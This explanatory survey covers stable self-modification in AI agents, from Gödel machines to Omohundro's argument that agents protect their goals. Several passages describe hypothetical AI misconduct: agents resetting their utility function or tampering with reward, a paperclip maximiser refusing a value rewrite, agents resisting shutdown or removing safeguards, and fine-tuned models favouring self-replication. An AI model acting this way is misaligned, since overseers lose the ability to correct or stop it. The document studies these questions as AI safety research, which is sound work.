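# Stable self-modification in agents that revise their own goals and representations

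## What an agent changes when it changes itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent's own operation makes to its rules, concepts or goals. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes, so the word covers people, chess programs and robots. People modify themselves when they break a habit or take up a new ambition. A computer program can do it more directly, by rewriting its own source code. Since 2003, researchers in AI, logic and philosophy have tried to specify when an agent that can modify itself stays stable. Stability can mean, for example, that the agent keeps pursuing its original goal or keeps a safeguard that its designers put in. This is hard because the agent has to judge each proposed change with machinery that the change may alter.

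Agents that modify themselves now exist. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts them by the part that changes: the underlying model, the context it works from (such as its memory), the tools it can call, or the architecture that connects these. Describing such a change requires some vocabulary, mostly from the mathematics of decision-making.

### Policies, utility functions and revision rules

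In the model that Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, start from, an agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent then observes. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history. A policy is a function from histories to actions, in other words a complete rule for what to do next whatever has happened. A utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to make the discounted sum of these numbers as high as it can:

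u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the successive histories, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that weights the near future more heavily than the distant future. The agent cannot see the future, so it calculates expected values from its own probabilities for what the environment will return.

In this basic model, the agent's actions cannot change the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues therefore split each action into two parts, an ordinary move in the world and a choice of the policy the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that chooses its current policy again does not modify itself. There are more policies than descriptions of policies, so the agent can choose only among those it has names for, such as the computable ones. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its behaviour changes because its later self acts on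 the new goal.

One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that resets the agent's utility function to the constant 1. After it sends the command, every outcome has maximum utility and chess no longer matters to it, so all that remains is to stop anyone from changing the function back. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent generally would not send such a command, because a later self with a different goal would serve its present goal badly.

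Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent has changed its policy or its goal, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. One such function assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes.

An agent can also change itself repeatedly. A revision rule is a function f that takes an agent's present rules, concepts or goals to the next ones, and a fixed point is a state x that the revision rule leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. For example, "halve the number" has a fixed point at zero, and repeated halving brings every other number closer to it, while "add one" has no fixed point.

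Philosophers of language have studied the possible outcomes of self-reference using sentences about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* describes a rule that starts from a guess about which sentences are true and revises it by checking what each sentence asserts against the current guess. The liar sentence ("this sentence is not true") alternates between true and not true forever. The truth-teller ("this sentence is true") keeps whichever value it starts with, since both are consistent. Suppose instead that sentence A asserts that B or C is true, B asserts that A is true, and C asserts that A is not true. Any starting guess then settles within three revisions, with A and B true and C not true. So a process that revises itself by its own standards may have no stable state, exactly one, or several with no basis for choosing between them.

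### Rule, mechanism and criterion

The list of parts in the survey leaves out what job each part does. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three jobs. A rule constrains how the system operates. A mechanism transforms rules. A criterion is the standard by which the system keeps or rejects a transformation. In the training of a neural network, the weights (the numbers that fix how the network responds) act as rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is the mechanism, and the loss function that scores the errors is the criterion. In slightly simplified notation, Koch writes a single modification as

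R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W)

where R is the rule, M the mechanism, N the criterion and W the state of the surroundings.

A single component can contain a rule, a mechanism and a criterion. Suppose an AI assistant is allowed to edit its own standing instructions, which are kept in one text file. "Answer in French" is a rule, "After each failed task, add a note on what went wrong" is a mechanism, and "keep only the notes that prevent repeated errors" is a criterion. A survey organized by component would group all three together, but editing the criterion has much wider effects than editing the rule.

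Koch sorts systems into four regimes by the deepest part of the system that changes. In the fixed regime, the system's organisation does not change. A finite automaton, a machine that moves from state to state by following a table, is fixed because its table never changes, even though its state does. The classification applies only to a stated period. A reflex that pulls the hand away from pain counts as fixed during one brief episode, although conditioning can change spinal reflexes over longer periods.

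In the local regime a low-level rule changes while the mechanism and the criterion stay put. Koch's example is the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, in which the strength V of a learned association changes after each trial by ΔV = αβ(λ − V). The constants α and β set the speed of learning, and λ is the most that the outcome can support. The animal's association grows stronger and the equation stays the same. (It also has a fixed point, at V = λ, where learning stops.)

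The structural regime covers changes to a control rule or to the mechanism itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of mental flexibility, people sort cards by a principle they must infer from feedback, and the experimenter changes it without warning. Someone who gives up "sort by colour" after a run of errors has changed a rule that governs a whole class of responses. Koch also places the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites its own improvement code, in this regime because people outside the program still specify what counts as an improvement.

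In the evaluative regime, the criterion itself changes. The chess agent that resets its utility function would belong here, but it exists only in a thought experiment, and Koch knows of no uncontroversial artificial case. When an artificial agent's reward function changes, either engineers have revised it or a higher criterion, itself unchanged, has determined the revision. The closest human case is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, where a person chooses something knowing that it will change their preferences in ways they cannot predict well.

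Koch proposes a test that could in principle distinguish local from structural changes, but reports no experiment that uses it. A structural change should alter how the agent learns across several new tasks, whereas a local change teaches the agent something new without changing how it approaches the next task.

Depth is also independent of self-knowledge. An update procedure can alter a rule even if the system has no description of that rule. Koch calls this blind modification. Modification is reflexive when the system's description of what it is changing helps cause the change. Having a description is not enough, because a person with a complete map of their own neurons could not adjust a synapse just by having the map.

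### Where the agent ends

Whether any of this counts as *self*-modification depends on the system boundary, the stated line between the agent and its surroundings. If the agent is only the network, a training run is not self-modification, because something outside the network changes its weights. If the agent also includes the optimiser, the same run is a local self-modification. Koch insists that drawing the wider boundary changes the object of study without changing the network inside it. An ordinary language model does not change its weights when it answers questions; its maker's training pipeline does.

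Authors who agree on the boundary can still disagree about whether a program modifies itself. In Q-learning, a program estimates how good each action is in each situation and updates those estimates from experience. For Everitt and colleagues, this is not self-modification, because they define a policy as a function of the whole history, and that function already includes the updates. Koch would count the updates as local self-modification, provided the updating procedure is inside the boundary. The disagreement is about which level of description to call the rule, so facts about Q-learning can't settle it.

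Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take this much further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, where they argue that agency itself is relative to a frame. A frame consists of a boundary, a choice of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a decision about what counts as adaptation. The boundary can shift, as in Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick counts as part of the person for some purposes. The principle for goals is needed because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can be described as having the goal of doing so. And any policy can count as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour one considers relevant. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

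*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that, on this view, agency belongs to the observer's perspective and can no longer be an objective feature of a system. This may be a real problem for a general science of agency, but it matters little for the study of self-modification. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet once someone has chosen the frame, a train's speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once an author has said what is inside the agent, whether something inside produced the change is a factual question. The argument becomes unreliable if the author moves that boundary partway through, for example by counting the optimiser as part of the agent when claiming that the agent improves itself, but as part of the surroundings when claiming that the agent's goal is safe from its own tampering.

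Drawing a formal boundary between an agent and its environment does not physically isolate the agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging, because nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, so she can improve herself, but she can also damage herself or change her original goals by accident.

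Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that it is modelled as part of the environment, so the environment can change it. An embodied design is a narrower category, in which the agent's goals or reasoning depend on a body that it must maintain. In a disembodied design, neither depends on keeping any particular body intact. A trading program on a rented server is embedded, since anyone with the password can edit it, but its design is disembodied if a copy on another server would work just as well.

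### Changing the standard of judgement

To accept or reject a change, an agent needs a criterion that stays fixed while it judges the change. Koch calls this local evaluative closure. It is local because the criterion has to stay fixed only during that judgment, and the agent can revise it later. The principle is close to true by definition, because a verdict reached while the criterion was changing would hardly count as determinate. It is useful for examining claims that a system "revises everything about itself", since one can ask what stayed fixed during each revision.

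Self-modification is harder to justify when the criterion for judging changes is itself up for revision. If an agent uses criterion N to justify replacing N with N′, the new criterion depends on the old one for its authority. If the agent uses a third criterion, its designers must justify that criterion and explain what would warrant changing it. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. The chess agent shows why the choice of criterion matters. Its reset throws away games it could have won, according to the utility function it had before the reset, but is flawless according to the one it has afterwards.

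Criteria can change despite the lock. Koch describes three ways this happens: the surroundings can reshape a criterion without anyone deciding on it, a person can commit to an experience whose effect on their values is uncertain, and a program can try a new criterion on a copy of itself and judge the results by the old one. In each case the agent still undertakes or judges the change from some standpoint, so any guarantee about the result holds only relative to that standpoint.

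The problem has begun to arise in working systems. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a search program in which AI agents that write code, papers or proofs improve alongside the AI evaluators that grade them. The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator does the grading while rival evaluators take a test on a fixed set of items with known answers, such as papers with recorded accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it beats it on that set. After a replacement, the program deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because keeping those scores would mix evidence from two standards.

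The fixed set, which they call the anchor, is what makes a guarantee possible. Write Q(e) for an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose that the program's estimate of each score is off by at most η. Then the evaluator with the highest estimate satisfies

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

since the error can flatter the newcomer by η and short-change the incumbent by η. This is local evaluative closure with numbers attached, and the inequality concerns performance on the anchor and nothing else. By Koch's reckoning the machine has probably not reached the evaluative regime, because the criterion at the top stays where its designers put it. One optional feature blurs the picture. Rivals can also earn credit for rejecting work that the displaced evaluator had accepted, so the test for the job changes from epoch to epoch, even though people wrote the recipe for the test.

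Two other systems follow a simpler order, finishing all revision before use. In *JET* (2026), a program revises the code of an automated judge against examples with known scores, then freezes the judge before it guides the agent on new tasks. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a reward that its builders test against counterexamples, repair, and then freeze during use.

### Reflective stability

A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep it when given the chance to change it in itself or in a successor. A successor is a later version of the agent, or a new agent, that the agent creates. The definition goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his writing, an agent is always stable "in some regard", so the same agent can be stable in its goal but unstable in how it makes decisions.

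Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* contrasts reflective stability with a weaker property, reflective consistency. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility clears some threshold. It is reflectively consistent because it will approve a successor that is also a satisficer. But it may equally approve a maximiser, an agent that always takes the best option, because building one is also likely to clear the threshold. There is therefore no assurance that a satisficer will remain one when it modifies itself.

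Features that designers never thought of as goals can be unstable too. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* describes a hypothetical program containing a search routine limited to 100 iterations. Its designers have proved that within this limit the search cannot find a malicious program able to take over the whole system. If more iterations give better results, the program has a reason to raise the limit. If it does so, the proof no longer applies.

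A goal can be reflectively stable and still be terrible for everyone except the agent that holds it. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. If it were offered a rewrite that would make it care about human welfare, it would assess the offer by the number of paperclips that would result. It would predict that a successor with other interests would make fewer, and so it would decline and keep its original goal.

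*Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky 2016, also published on Arbital) describes the general pattern: an agent with property X prefers to keep X, while an otherwise similar agent with X′ prefers to keep X′. As with the truth-teller sentence, there are two fixed points, and nothing inside the process favours either. According to the essay, a sufficiently capable AI will learn general relativity whether or not anyone programmed it in, but further learning will not correct a desire for paperclips. A designer who makes an agent's goals stable therefore also preserves any errors in them.

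### Wanting, verifying and settling

"Is this agent stable under self-modification?" runs together three questions, and an agent can pass on one and fail on another.

Reflective stability concerns whether an agent wants to keep a feature, meaning only that its own way of choosing ranks keeping the feature above changing it. Current language models provide weak evidence about how easily such preferences shift. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning gave models a description of what they are that included no goals or preferences. Some of the fine-tuned models more often rejected changes to what the description said they were, and more often approved of self-replication, than the original models did. The models only made single choices in hypothetical scenarios, without tools or access to their own weights, so it is unknown whether these preferences would carry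 over into action.

Another question is whether the agent can verify that a successor has the feature. An agent may want its successor to share its goal and still be unable to check that it does, especially when the successor is more capable. Demski and Garrabrant note that the first agent holds all the power in that it decides what to build, while the successor holds all the power in that it is far more intelligent. The check has to work more than once, since successors build successors. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties tile, meaning that they pass from agent to successor through every further self-modification. His reason is safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system later has a motive to remove it, whether by editing itself or by manipulating the people in charge.

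Even if every change passes the test, repeated changes are not guaranteed to settle down. By the inequality above, the agent can lose up to 2η on the anchor each time it changes its evaluator. If displaced evaluators are no longer candidates, it can lose up to 2nη over n changes.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied settling directly by giving six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had converged. Over 54 runs, the choice of model generally mattered more than the wording of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared convergence every time. GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs, and in one run that Stroganov extended by hand,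 it was still elaborating its prompt at the 101st version. Declaring convergence is weaker than reaching a fixed point, because a model that stops might still change the prompt if someone started the loop again.

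## The Gödel machine and rewriting only on proof, from 2003

One way to keep self-modification safe is to allow a rewrite only after proving that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses this rule in its design for a program that can rewrite all of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

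### The design

The machine runs in discrete steps until its lifetime ends at step T. Its memory is a string of bits, s, which holds a clock, the inputs from the environment, the outputs, and the software, p. The initial software has two parts that share the processor. A problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a mediocre one. A proof searcher looks for better software.

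"Better" means better according to a utility function u. In the typical case, u is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step t until the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment and r(t) is the reward at step t. Because the lifetime is limited, time spent searching for proofs leaves less time to collect reward, and u reflects this.

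To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs premises. Schmidhuber writes them into the initial software as axioms, which cover:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory;
- what computing and acting cost, and which inputs count as reward or punishment;
- how the environment may react, which can be as loose as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one;
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling;
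- the contents of the memory at the start, including the software itself;
- the utility function.

Schmidhuber points out that software can contain a complete description of itself, because a program can include code that prints the program.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write out proofs line by line. A technique can add a line only by calling an instruction that appends an axiom, applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, or records something the machine has just read from its own memory. This means no invalid step can enter a proof. The searcher works in rounds, each with twice the total time of the last, and gives every technique a share of that time in proportion to a probability that the machine's designers set beforehand.

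A technique also writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would rewrite p. The search succeeds when the last line of the proof is the target theorem:

u[state at t₁ with switchbit = 1] > u[state at t₁ with switchbit = 0]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. While it stays at 0, the machine continues with p and keeps searching. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem and switching programs take time. Once the target theorem appears, a checking routine confirms that t₁ is still in the future, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to *switchprog*. The new program can then overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

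### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem holds for any utility function that can be written formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, any rewrite that the machine makes after proving the target theorem is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting *switchprog* now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different *switchprog* later.

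If the switchbit stays at 0, the search continues, so the utility of leaving it at 0 already includes the value of any rewrites the search would later find. A rewrite with higher utility than this option is therefore better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change it can prove will not make things worse.

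A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the hardware and the initial proof searcher. It has to beat what this searcher would find in the time left, so a mediocre rewrite can qualify if the searcher is poor. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement, since a machine that never finds a proof never changes. The assumption that the axioms are consistent is weak, because consistent axioms can still be false, and the machine may then prove that a harmful rewrite is a good one.

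### Switching now or searching on

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and its present software earns 1 unit of reward per hour. Its proof searcher has found rewrite A, which takes an hour to install, during which the machine earns nothing. A deletes the proof searcher to free computing time, and the machine then earns 2 units per hour. Switching now would yield 999 × 2 = 1,998 units.

Suppose also that w more hours of searching would turn up rewrite B, which takes an hour to install as well but earns 3 units per hour. Waiting for B would yield

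w + 3(999 − w) = 2,997 − 2w

If B is 600 hours away, waiting yields 1,797 units, so the target theorem for A is true. If B is 100 hours away, waiting yields 2,797 units, so the theorem is false and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The break-even point is when B is just under 500 hours away.

Now suppose that A leaves the searcher running at its old speed. If finding B takes another 100 hours of searching, the machine can install A, earn 2 units per hour during the search, and then install B. This earns a total of 2,894 units, more than it would earn by waiting. The result fits Schmidhuber's view that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is 8 pm, an agent has no food in the fridge, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should set off now without having worked out the best route.

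A real machine would rarely know how far away B was. But it only needs to prove which option has the higher utility, and it can do that without calculating either utility. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the brief time the change takes to install.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) are less optimistic in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They studied an agent that takes a default action unless it can prove that another is at least as good. If the default is to keep choosing future actions by proof, the agent is essentially a Gödel machine. They argue that this default makes the target theorem very difficult to prove, because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

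### Rewriting the utility function

The utility function is part of the software, so *switchprog* can overwrite it too. But the target theorem compares the two options using the present utility function, so switching to a new one has to score higher under the old one. If the chess agent from the previous section were a Gödel machine, it would have to prove that resetting its utility function leads to more wins, which it could not do with true axioms. A Gödel machine might still switch to a formula that ranks all outcomes in the same order but takes less time to compute.

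After such a change, the new function would govern the next rewrite, which raises the worry that a series of approved changes could lead somewhere bad. Schmidhuber answers that the first proof already covers the whole series, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new software will go on to do, including any rewrites it makes. This makes the first proof very demanding, since it has to hold for the effects of changes that the machine hasn't yet found.

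The Gödel machine can drop its own requirement of proof. Schmidhuber describes environments where the most rewarding course is to repeat one simple action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time, so the rule "rewrite only on proof" is not reflectively stable in every environment. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a more restrictive variant, which adapts a different self-improvement program to match the Gödel machine and supplies the axioms and the utility function as read-only data.

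### Why nobody has built one

Some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit is one of those statements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, make this limit more precise. They call any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects updates a gate, and they score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept all the improvements and nothing else. For any such gate, one can write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the program being replaced scores 0, the gate either accepts an update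 that doesn't raise the score or rejects one that does.

A gate that requires proof avoids false approvals but misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every update the gate would accept by working through all possible proofs, but no computer can list every real improvement, because some of them replace a program that never halts, and no method can list all the programs that never halt. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted updates would give a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

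It's unclear how much this matters in practice, since the missed improvements could all be trivial. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. He adds that many undecidability results concern infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime faces a limited number of events. Moser and colleagues likewise find that a gate can be both reliable and complete if it has a finite list of candidates and a time limit for testing each one, but the guarantee then covers only the time-limited score.

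Time may be the more serious problem. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher is as fast as the best proof technique up to a constant factor, but that factor is one divided by the technique's initial probability. If the programming language has 10 equally likely instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a factor of 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, 10²⁰ steps take about 3,000 years. Designers can shorten the search by giving the machine useful theorems to start with, but Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

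The axioms may also be false of the real machine. A hardware axiom might state that the instruction pointer, which marks the machine's place in its program, rises by one at each step unless the program jumps. A memory fault can break that rule, and proofs that rely on it then no longer apply to the real machine. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors. He suggests a version in which theorems hold only with a stated probability, and says it may be the most realistic approach. The machine could then show only that a rewrite is probably better.

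No full implementation exists. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Steunebrink, a researcher from Schmidhuber's group, described his attempt to build one. He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can inspect and change its own internal state about 50 million times per second on an ordinary desktop computer. He was still working on describing Sleight's rules of execution within a program running on Sleight. It was also uncertain how well automated theorem provers would work, since their methods usually require that the system they analyze doesn't change, and here that system would include the running prover. He warned that a machine that modifies itself in place might permanently disable itself. Some later designs don't require formal proof. *Statistical Gödel Machines*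 (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that accepts statistical evidence of improvement instead.

### What no series of revisions can decide

Even a self-revising machine without these practical difficulties would face a limit. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) considers decision tasks, which are yes-or-no questions to be answered for every natural number, such as "is n prime?". The agent may consult a resource A, a fixed source of answers such as a database. A task is computable relative to A if some program with access to A always halts with the right answer.

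Lu's theorem covers agents that can rewrite everything, including the procedure that produces their improvements, as long as a program with access to A could carry out each step. If such an agent's whole run, including its revisions, always halts with the right answer to a task, then the task is computable relative to A. The proof treats the agent's changing parts as data. One fixed program can store the current solver, evaluator and improver, carry out each revision, and give the agent's final answer, so it can decide the same task.

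It follows that no such agent can solve the halting problem relative to A, the problem of deciding whether a given program with access to A halts when it receives its own code number as input. Any program meant to decide this would fail on another program built to halt exactly when the first one predicts that it won't. This holds however many times the agent revises itself, and even if it adds improvers that improve the improver. Lu applies the theorem to the Gödel machine, provided that its proof search, execution and access to the environment are all computable relative to A. Combined with the result of Moser and colleagues, the theorem implies that an agent with only computable resources cannot become a perfect judge of its own revisions by revising itself.

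Rewriting its own code cannot extend what an agent can decide, but an outside source can if it supplies answers that the agent could not have computed from A.

The theorem still allows an agent to improve a great deal, because "computable relative to A" sets no limit on time or memory. A program that needs a century to answer a question and a successor that needs a second are equal by this measure. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps a growing table of answers it has worked out. The number of questions it can answer quickly grows without end, but it never leaves the class of tasks it started in. An agent may also start far from the best program in its class and keep getting closer for as long as it runs.

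Lu's experiments include a modest case of such improvement. Programs had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 questions, and Lu measured the share of likely inputs that the answers had settled, averaged over the course of the questioning. After the common inputs changed, a program that kept revising its list of questions averaged 49.7%, compared with 9.4% for one with a frozen list. A simple method with no self-revision, which chose each question afresh from a current sample of inputs, reached 53.2% with less computation.

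## Whether an agent would keep its goals, from 2008

A Gödel machine keeps its utility function because it can adopt a replacement only if it proves that the replacement scores higher under the current one. An agent without this rule may also have reason to keep its goals. Omohundro (2007) made this case in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a March 2008 conference. He counted protecting the utility function among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, by which he meant tendencies they will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them.

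### Omohundro's argument

The transcript of his conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), starts from a thin definition. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal can be anything, and so can the technology. The argument then needs four premises:

1. The agent can change its own software or hardware, and it judges such a change as it judges any other action, by how well it serves the present goal.
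2. Whatever goal the agent has after the change will direct everything it does from then on.
3. A later self with a different goal will usually achieve less of the present one.
4. The agent can foresee all this.

The agent will therefore usually prefer keeping its goal to changing it. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. It would then work against what it used to want, so while it still loves books, it has good reason not to listen to the arsonist.

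The second premise makes every edit matter more, because the benefit of a faster algorithm and the harm from a mistake that alters the goal both last for the rest of the agent's existence. Omohundro infers that such agents will study themselves closely before they edit anything, and that they will write their goals down explicitly so that later versions know which goal their own edits should serve.

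All this assumes that the agent has a definite goal to protect. Omohundro expects it to have one because of an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will spend money travelling in circles and end up no better off by their own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of waste only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Rivals exploit only the flaws they have found, but an agent that can inspect itself may look for all its flaws and remove those that take little enough effort to fix. The argument suggests that agents face pressure towards maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show how far any particular system would move in that direction.

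In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects to the word "drives" and prefers "unintended instrumental actions". The objection is fair, since none of the four premises refers to an urge. A chess agent would protect its goal of winning because losing that goal, like losing its queen, would make it less likely to win.

### The first formal versions

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modeled self-modification mathematically in 2011. In their model, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, some of the agent's actions replace the program it will run next. The agent can value such an action by predicting what the new program would do and judging that behavior by its current utility function.

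Bill Hibbard proved a version of the goal-preservation argument in 2012. He showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but other optimal policies might modify themselves all the time. Hibbard ruled these out by assuming that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that covered every optimal policy without that assumption. They reasoned that a designer needs to know that nothing can go wrong, which the existence of one good policy does not show.

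### Three ways to value a change

Their 2016 paper shows that the answer depends on how the agent calculates the value of its future. They compare three kinds of agent. Write u₁ for the utility function the agent starts with and u₂, u₃ and so on for the ones it has at later steps. A hedonistic agent scores each stage of the future with the utility function it will have by then:

E[ u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + … ]

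Ignorant and realistic agents both score the whole future with the utility function they have now:

E[ u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … ]

These two differ in the E, which averages over the futures that the agent predicts. The ignorant agent predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. The realistic agent predicts that each action will be chosen by the policy it has at that time.

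Take an agent that makes paperclips and can rewrite its goal. If it keeps the goal, it will make 100 paperclips. If it switches to a goal that scores idleness at 1,000, it will sit idle and make none. (The model confines utilities to the range from 0 to 1, but dividing everything by 1,000 changes nothing.)

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keeps it |
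| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |

The ignorant agent's second 100 is wrong because the agent leaves out the effect of the switch on its own behaviour, and so predicts that it will keep making paperclips afterwards. If it settles such ties by tossing a coin, it has an even chance of ruining its output at the first opportunity to switch, and about one chance in a thousand of keeping its goal through ten such opportunities.

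Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that always sets the utility function to the constant 1 is optimal. It earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible because utility cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore has an incentive to make this change. Afterwards, it might pursue only its own survival to keep collecting utility, or it might be indifferent to being shut down.

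For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in which successor they select have exactly the same value, so the agent may damage itself by accident. The theorem also shows why Hibbard's proposition is weak. The proposition holds for ignorant agents too, but keeping the goal and discarding it are both optimal for the ignorant paperclip maker.

The theorem for the realistic agent is the one that supports Omohundro. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic measure, then every policy it later gives itself will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To see why, suppose the agent selects a successor policy that would choose badly after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, this flaw lowers the expected value of selecting that policy. The agent would have scored higher by taking the same action in the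 world and keeping its original policy, so an optimal agent would have done that. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

The realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as its choices remain equally good. It may also adopt a policy that would behave badly in situations its own actions will never lead to. The result covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess agent whose utility is the reward it receives won't reset its utility function, but it could still tamper with the chess program to receive the reward without winning. Omohundro had noticed the same danger in a robot told to maximize the number in its register of wins. He proposed defining the utility function by what should happen in the world.

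Everitt and colleagues concede that their realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they define performance and realistic value by the same quantity. The theorem is more useful as a list of what an agent needs to behave as Omohundro predicted. The agent has to judge the future by its current goal and predict how its modifications will affect its later choices.

### When the assumptions fail

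The theorem for realistic agents assumes that beliefs and utility are independent of self-modifications. Deleting every record of self-modification from a history would change neither the utility of that history nor the probability of the next percept. So a self-modification can affect utility and percepts only through the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues regard the assumption about beliefs as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

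Omohundro gave two exceptions to his argument that an agent would preserve its utility function. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that measures the total time for which the function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The agent would do best by overwriting the stored function. The second is an agent short of memory, which might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that is to do one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has a proof either way, it can delete the instruction that no longer applies. Neither exception is very troubling, because designers are unlikely to choose the self-referring function, and deleting an instruction that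 no longer applies doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

Other agents can give an agent a stronger reason to change its goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the observation that an agent may gain by changing its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and then showing the change to an opponent, who may decide not to attack. Miller and colleagues extend this to promises. Suppose an agent promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, rewarding her would only make the agent worse off, so Alice doesn't believe the promise and doesn't cooperate. If the agent visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking the promise would greatly lower its utility, Alice can believe it, and the agent ends up better off by its old utility function.

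The paperclip maker can be in the same position. Suppose that its programmers intend to shut it down once it has made 100 paperclips, but would leave it running if its utility function gave half its weight to their wishes. With that mixed goal, it would make 300 paperclips. The realistic agent compares 300 with 100 and changes its goal. It still judges by its present utility function, so Omohundro's first premise holds. The third fails because a later self with a different goal achieves more of the present goal.

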